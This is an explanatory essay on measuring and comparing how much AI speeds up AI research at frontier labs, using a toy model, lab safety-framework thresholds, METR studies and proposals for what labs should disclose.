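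The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses 2024 as its reference point. One way for a model to reach the highest level for self-improvement is to cause a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. People can check the speedup from dates, without having to estimate how fast a lab would progress if it had no AI, which nobody can observe. But OpenAI has far more chips than it did in 2024, so faster releases alone would not show how much AI contributed.

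In the 2025 METR pilot study mentioned earlier, eight experts and ten skilled forecasters judged whether AI would advance as far in a two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 to 2024. METR defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much training compute as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

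To compare two models, METR asks how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. An imaginary panel of experts would judge whether the models have "the same performance" by comparing their economic value. METR still saw signs that some participants had understood the question differently.

METR's definition doesn't require AI to cause the acceleration, so a huge increase in spending on chips could meet it. The participants thought this unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mostly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

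| | Speed-up in progress | Compared with | Must AI be the cause? | Software speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2x | Progress without AI automation | Yes | 3x |
| METR | 3x | 2018 to 2024 | No | 5x |
| OpenAI | 5x | 2024 | Yes | 9x |

The last column assumes that software accounted for half of progress in the comparison period and that training compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Under these assumptions, only Anthropic's 3x is a value of M. The other two figures compare today's software progress with that of an earlier period, when labs had fewer people and chips and perhaps easier discoveries to make.

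Anthropic wants to measure "the model's contribution to the pace of AI development" separately from other causes such as headcount and compute. Its definition can exclude the progress that extra chips would have produced without AI, but not the effect of those chips on how useful the model is. Suppose two labs in the toy model use the same AI, which multiplies their research labour by 6. With E at 1, M is 1.71 and overall progress is 1.36 times as fast. With E at 4, M is 3 and overall progress is exactly twice as fast, so the same model reaches Anthropic's threshold at the second lab but falls well short of it at the first.

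## Putting two claims on the same conditions

Suppose lab Y reports a progress multiplier of 1.6 and lab Z reports 1.8. It is tempting to conclude that Z has the better model. To find out, someone has to work out what both models would do in the same lab:

1. Check that both figures measure the same quantity, and convert them if they don't.
2. Align the baselines.
3. Work out the labour multiplier that each figure implies.
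4. Recalculate M for both models with the same copies, experiment compute, integration and research agenda.
5. Repeat the calculation under other plausible assumptions, especially about the elasticity of substitution.
6. Report the range of results, or say that no comparison is possible.

### Checking the quantity and the baseline

Many comparisons should stop at the first step. For example, METR published figures of 1.8x and about 2x in November 2026, but the two are barely related.

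The 1.8x comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight.

The 2x figure describes a whole company and comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. METR also thought AI's help probably caused most of the acceleration.

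So no calculation can convert between the 1.8x and the 2x, because the 1.8x measures people's time on one task compared with using an older model, while the 2x measures overall progress compared with an earlier period.

The 2x can at least give a rough value of M. If the old pace was 1 and AI caused more than half of the rise to 2, progress without that help would now run at less than 1.5, so AI makes overall progress between 1.33 and 2 times as fast. If software accounts for half of overall progress, M is between 1.67 and 3. Using both ends of METR's interval widens the range for M to about 1.3 to 5. Even that range may be too low, because researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period.

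Baselines are easier to align when both labs report the same quantity. Suppose Y measures its progress relative to using no AI, but Z measures its own relative to using models from 2024. If those older models would make Z's research 1.15 times as fast as it would be with no AI, Z's multiplier relative to no AI is 1.8 × 1.15, or about 2.1. From here on, both labs report software progress relative to no AI.

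### Recovering the labour multipliers

Y's experiment compute, E, is 1. Z has four times as much compute per researcher, so its E is 4. Solving the toy model's formula for the labour multiplier gives its value for each M.

Y's output is 1 without AI and 1.6 with AI. With AI, a fixed piece of research therefore takes 1/1.6 = 0.625 units of time. Experiments take 0.5 units, which leaves 0.125 for work by people and AI. That work took 0.5 units without AI, so the labour multiplier is 0.5/0.125 = 4.

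Z's output is 1.6 without AI and 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88 with it, so the same research takes 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 units of time without AI and 1 / 2.88 = 0.347 with it. Experiments take 0.125 in both cases, which leaves 0.5 for labour without AI and 0.222 with it. The labour multiplier is therefore 0.5 / 0.222 = 2.25.

| | Labour multiplier | M at E = 1 | M at E = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y's model | 4 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
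| Z's model | 2.25 | 1.38 | 1.80 |

The ranking reverses when the two models are compared at the same level of compute. Y reported the lower multiplier, but its model speeds up research more at either level. Z reported the higher multiplier because it has more chips per researcher.

This method attributes the whole speed-up to labour. If Y's model also helped researchers learn 20% more from each hour of chip time, its labour multiplier would be only 2.4. Its M at E = 4 would then be 2.0, still above Z's 1.8. No labour multiplier could produce a reported M above the toy model's ceiling, such as 2.2 at E = 1. Such a result would mean the elasticity is higher than 0.5 or the AI is also improving how the lab uses its chips.

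### How the elasticity changes the ranking

With a Cobb-Douglas function and equal weights, the labour multiplier is the square of M, whatever the compute. Y's is 2.56 and Z's is 3.24, so Z's model is better after all. Other elasticities give these results:

| Elasticity | Labour multiplier, Y | Labour multiplier, Z | M at E = 1, Y | M at E = 1, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
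| 0.6 | 3.18 | 2.47 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 2.73 | 2.89 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 3.24 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 4.10 | 1.60 | 2.29 |

Y's model is better if the elasticity is below about 0.75, and Z's is better if it is above. Existing estimates run from roughly zero to 2.58, which is too wide a range to determine which model is better.

Some pairs of claims are less sensitive to the elasticity. If Z had reported its 1.8 at E = 1 and Y its 1.6 at E = 4, Z's model would be better at any elasticity up to about 1.5.

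Errors in the reported figures also matter, most of all near the ceiling. If Y's true M is between 1.5 and 1.7, its labour multiplier in the toy model is between 3 and 5.7. The same error of 0.1 either way in Z's figure gives a range of only 2.1 to 2.5.

### Copies, integration and research agenda

So far, the comparison has equalised only compute, so the labour multipliers of 4 and 2.25 still reflect everything else the two labs do differently. The examples below use the toy model at E = 1, where Y's model gives an M of 1.60 and Z's gives 1.38.

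Suppose Y runs twice as many copies per researcher as Z. Z's AI adds 1.25 units of labour, so with as many copies as Y it might add 2.5. Z's M would then be 1.56, almost equal to Y's. If Y ran three times as many copies as Z, the same adjustment would raise Z's M to 1.65, above Y's. Both adjustments favour Z because they ignore that extra copies duplicate some work and use chips that experiments need.

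Integration could explain the gap just as well. Suppose AI does 80% of the research work at Y and 60% at Z, measured by how long people would take. By Amdahl's law, Y's model must do its share 16 times as fast as people, and Z's model 13.5 times as fast. If Z also gave its model 80% of the work, and the model kept the same speed, Z's labour multiplier would rise to 3.86 and its M to 1.59. But Z's staff may have kept the other tasks because the model does them badly.

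A different research agenda could widen the gap. If Z's 1.8 came from theoretical work with a labour weight of 0.9, the labour multiplier behind it would be only 1.84. Z's model would then give an M of 1.30 for ordinary experiments.

One way to equalise copies and experiments together is to price both. METR (2026) suggests measuring AI use, experiments and human labour in dollars and finding an AI's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human labour becomes better value than the AI. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so comparing models at equal token budgets would have ignored most of the spending.

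METR's estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,000. People need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, so even the best model produced only a little over 1% improvement before people became more cost-effective. Those figures cover AI working alone. A multiplier for a real lab has to include people working with AI, and METR says an experiment on that would be hard to organise.

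### Claims from different dates

A lab might report that AI makes its research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a year later that its new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did. Multiplying the two gives a 3x speedup over no AI. This is correct only if the compute per researcher, the number of model copies, the way AI is integrated into the work and the research agenda stayed the same.

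In the toy model, the conditions can't all have stayed the same. An M of 1.5 at E = 1 implies a labour multiplier of 3, and extra labour can't raise M above 2 at that level of compute. Suppose the lab quadrupled its experiment compute per researcher during the year, raising E from 1 to 4. The old model would then give an M of 2.14. The new model gives 4.29, which implies a labour multiplier of 24. At E = 1, the new model would give only 1.92. The new model's M is therefore twice the old model's at E = 4 and about 1.3 times at E = 1, so the 3x figure is wrong at both levels of compute.

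A model with a labour multiplier of 4 has a progress multiplier (M) of 1.6 when compute per researcher (E) is 1, and 2.0 when E is 2. Doubling compute per researcher therefore raises M by a quarter with the same model. If a lab tests a new model at a higher E than the old one, it might credit the new model with gains that came from the extra compute. The lab could avoid this error by testing the old model again under the new conditions.

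Usage can change within weeks. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, rose 62% between September and October 2026. If AI labour in the base case grew by that much with no change of model, M would rise from 1.60 to 1.71 in a month.

Chaining also fails when the two figures cover different work. Redwood Research's 1.55x for research labour at Anthropic in April 2026 shouldn't be multiplied by METR's 1.8x for Fable 5 to get 2.8x. METR's figure is for speeding up a script, which is a small and unusually measurable part of research. It also uses Opus 4.6 as the starting point, but Anthropic's staff already had Mythos Preview in April.

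Multipliers reported over several years need a fixed baseline. If progress gets 30% faster every year and a company always compares itself with the previous year, it will report 1.3x every time, even though after four years its progress is almost 2.9 times as fast as in the first year. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) want every company to follow the same procedure: measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This procedure can detect gradual acceleration only if the baseline comes from a fixed period.

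Capability scores are one way to check these claims. In simulations by Epoch AI, a doubling of the pace of progress was reliably visible in the scores within two to three months. But the scores can't show whether AI, extra chips or extra staff caused the speedup, and outsiders get them late. According to thezvi, including Anthropic's unreleased models raised an estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x.

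### What a lab would have to publish

Few of these adjustments are possible with the information labs publish now. A short statement of conditions would be enough for most of them. Lab Y's might look like this, with invented details:

| Condition | Y's statement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Software progress, measured by the training compute needed for fixed test scores |
| Baseline | No AI in research, the same 500 researchers, free to choose their own work |
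| Copies | 2,000 on average at high reasoning effort, using 5% of research compute |
| Experiment compute | 40 H100s per researcher, after subtracting the chips that run AI |
| Integration | AI does 80% of the work, people review all code, agents have no internet access |
| Research agenda | 70% ordinary experiments, 20% large training runs, 10% theory |
| Period and method | July to September 2026, staff survey checked against a small trial |
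| Result | M = 1.6, range 1.5 to 1.7 |

If the lab converted its result from another quantity, it should also give the elasticity and software share it used.

Companies already hold much of this information. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and rated how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive to share. Eight of them would help with a comparison:

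| What a comparison needs | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Labour multiplier | Trials of people with AI, people alone and AI alone | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Labour multiplier, at less cost | Staff surveys | High | Low |
| Baseline staff | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
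| Copies and experiment compute | How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Balance of labour and compute | Compute's share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| Integration | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Restrictions on AI | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

None of these metrics is enough on its own to determine M. For example, a rising share of spending on compute could mean that AI is replacing people, that training runs have grown or that chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may sort the same activities into different categories, so two labs could fill in the table honestly and still produce entries that aren't comparable.

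### Finding the missing elasticity

A full statement from each lab would still leave the elasticity unknown. Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to disclose how fast algorithms are improving inside labs, how R&D spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model, which METR has now piloted on a small scale.

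A lab could run the proposed randomised experiment for the elasticity by assigning teams to four groups, one for each combination of normal or quadrupled labour and normal or quadrupled compute. If the teams with more compute gain more from the extra labour, the elasticity is below 1, and if they gain less, it is above 1. The lab would need enough teams to tell a real difference from luck.

Using AI for the extra labour would cost less, but AI labour may substitute for experiments differently from human labour, so the result might not apply to both.

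The useful answer in the cheaper survey of managers is the one about doubling both researchers and compute. If doubling both helps more than the two separate gains multiplied together, the elasticity is below 1. In the toy model, the separate gains are 1.33 each and multiply to 1.78, but doubling both gives 2. With Cobb-Douglas, the separate gains multiply to exactly 2, and few managers could detect the difference between 1.78 and 2.

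OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. To keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Suppose respondents meant that their team would get as much done with either cut as it would without agents, and suppose agents multiply each person's labour by the same factor. Then 60% of the staff with agents match the whole staff without them, so the labour multiplier is 1/0.6, or 1.67. The compute answer implies a similar 1.75 in the toy model, but only 1.43 under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights.

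Those answers suggest an elasticity near 0.5, but they don't settle the question, because Cobb-Douglas fits both equally well if labour has a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.5. The survey is more useful for estimating M at OpenAI, since both models give about 1.25 for a typical team. That estimate covers only frontier coding agents, and people may be poor at judging how they would cope without them. Such a survey may still be good enough for estimating a lab's own M under its present conditions.

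### Cost and confidentiality

The division of compute is the most important item for comparing labs and also the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate its sensitivity as high because competitors would learn from it how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. They suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Those totals would help people track the industry but not compare Y with Z.

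One solution is for each lab to recalculate its own M for an agreed reference lab and publish the result at several elasticities. An outside auditor could check the inputs without revealing them. Z would then publish 1.38 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.80 for an elasticity of 1, and competitors would not see its compute figures. (They could work out Z's E if it also published the 1.8 from its own lab, so it would have to keep that private.)

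METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how far an audit can go at present. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could also disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. According to thezvi, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to apply the result to another lab.

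That trade-off is reasonable for deciding whether one company has crossed a safety threshold, since the auditor has seen the evidence, but poor for comparing companies unless the same auditor examines all of them by the same method. OpenAI argues that governments should require labs to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such a requirement would be much more useful if it also fixed the definitions instead of letting each company choose its own.

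### When one number is enough

A lab tracking its own multiplier over time often needs only a single number. If it asks similar staff the same question every quarter, and its compute per researcher, use of AI and research agenda hardly change, a rise from 1.3x to 1.5x probably means its models have improved. The number may be biased, but a constant bias won't hide the trend.

A lab choosing between two models for its own researchers also needs only one number, the ratio of the output it gets with each. It doesn't need a no-AI baseline or an elasticity, because the staff and chips would be the same with either model. It could assign the models to teams at random for a month and compare the teams' output.

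Such a multiplier applies only while the conditions stay the same. When the lab doubles its chips per researcher or lets agents launch experiments without approval, it should measure the old model again under the new conditions and start a new series from that measurement.
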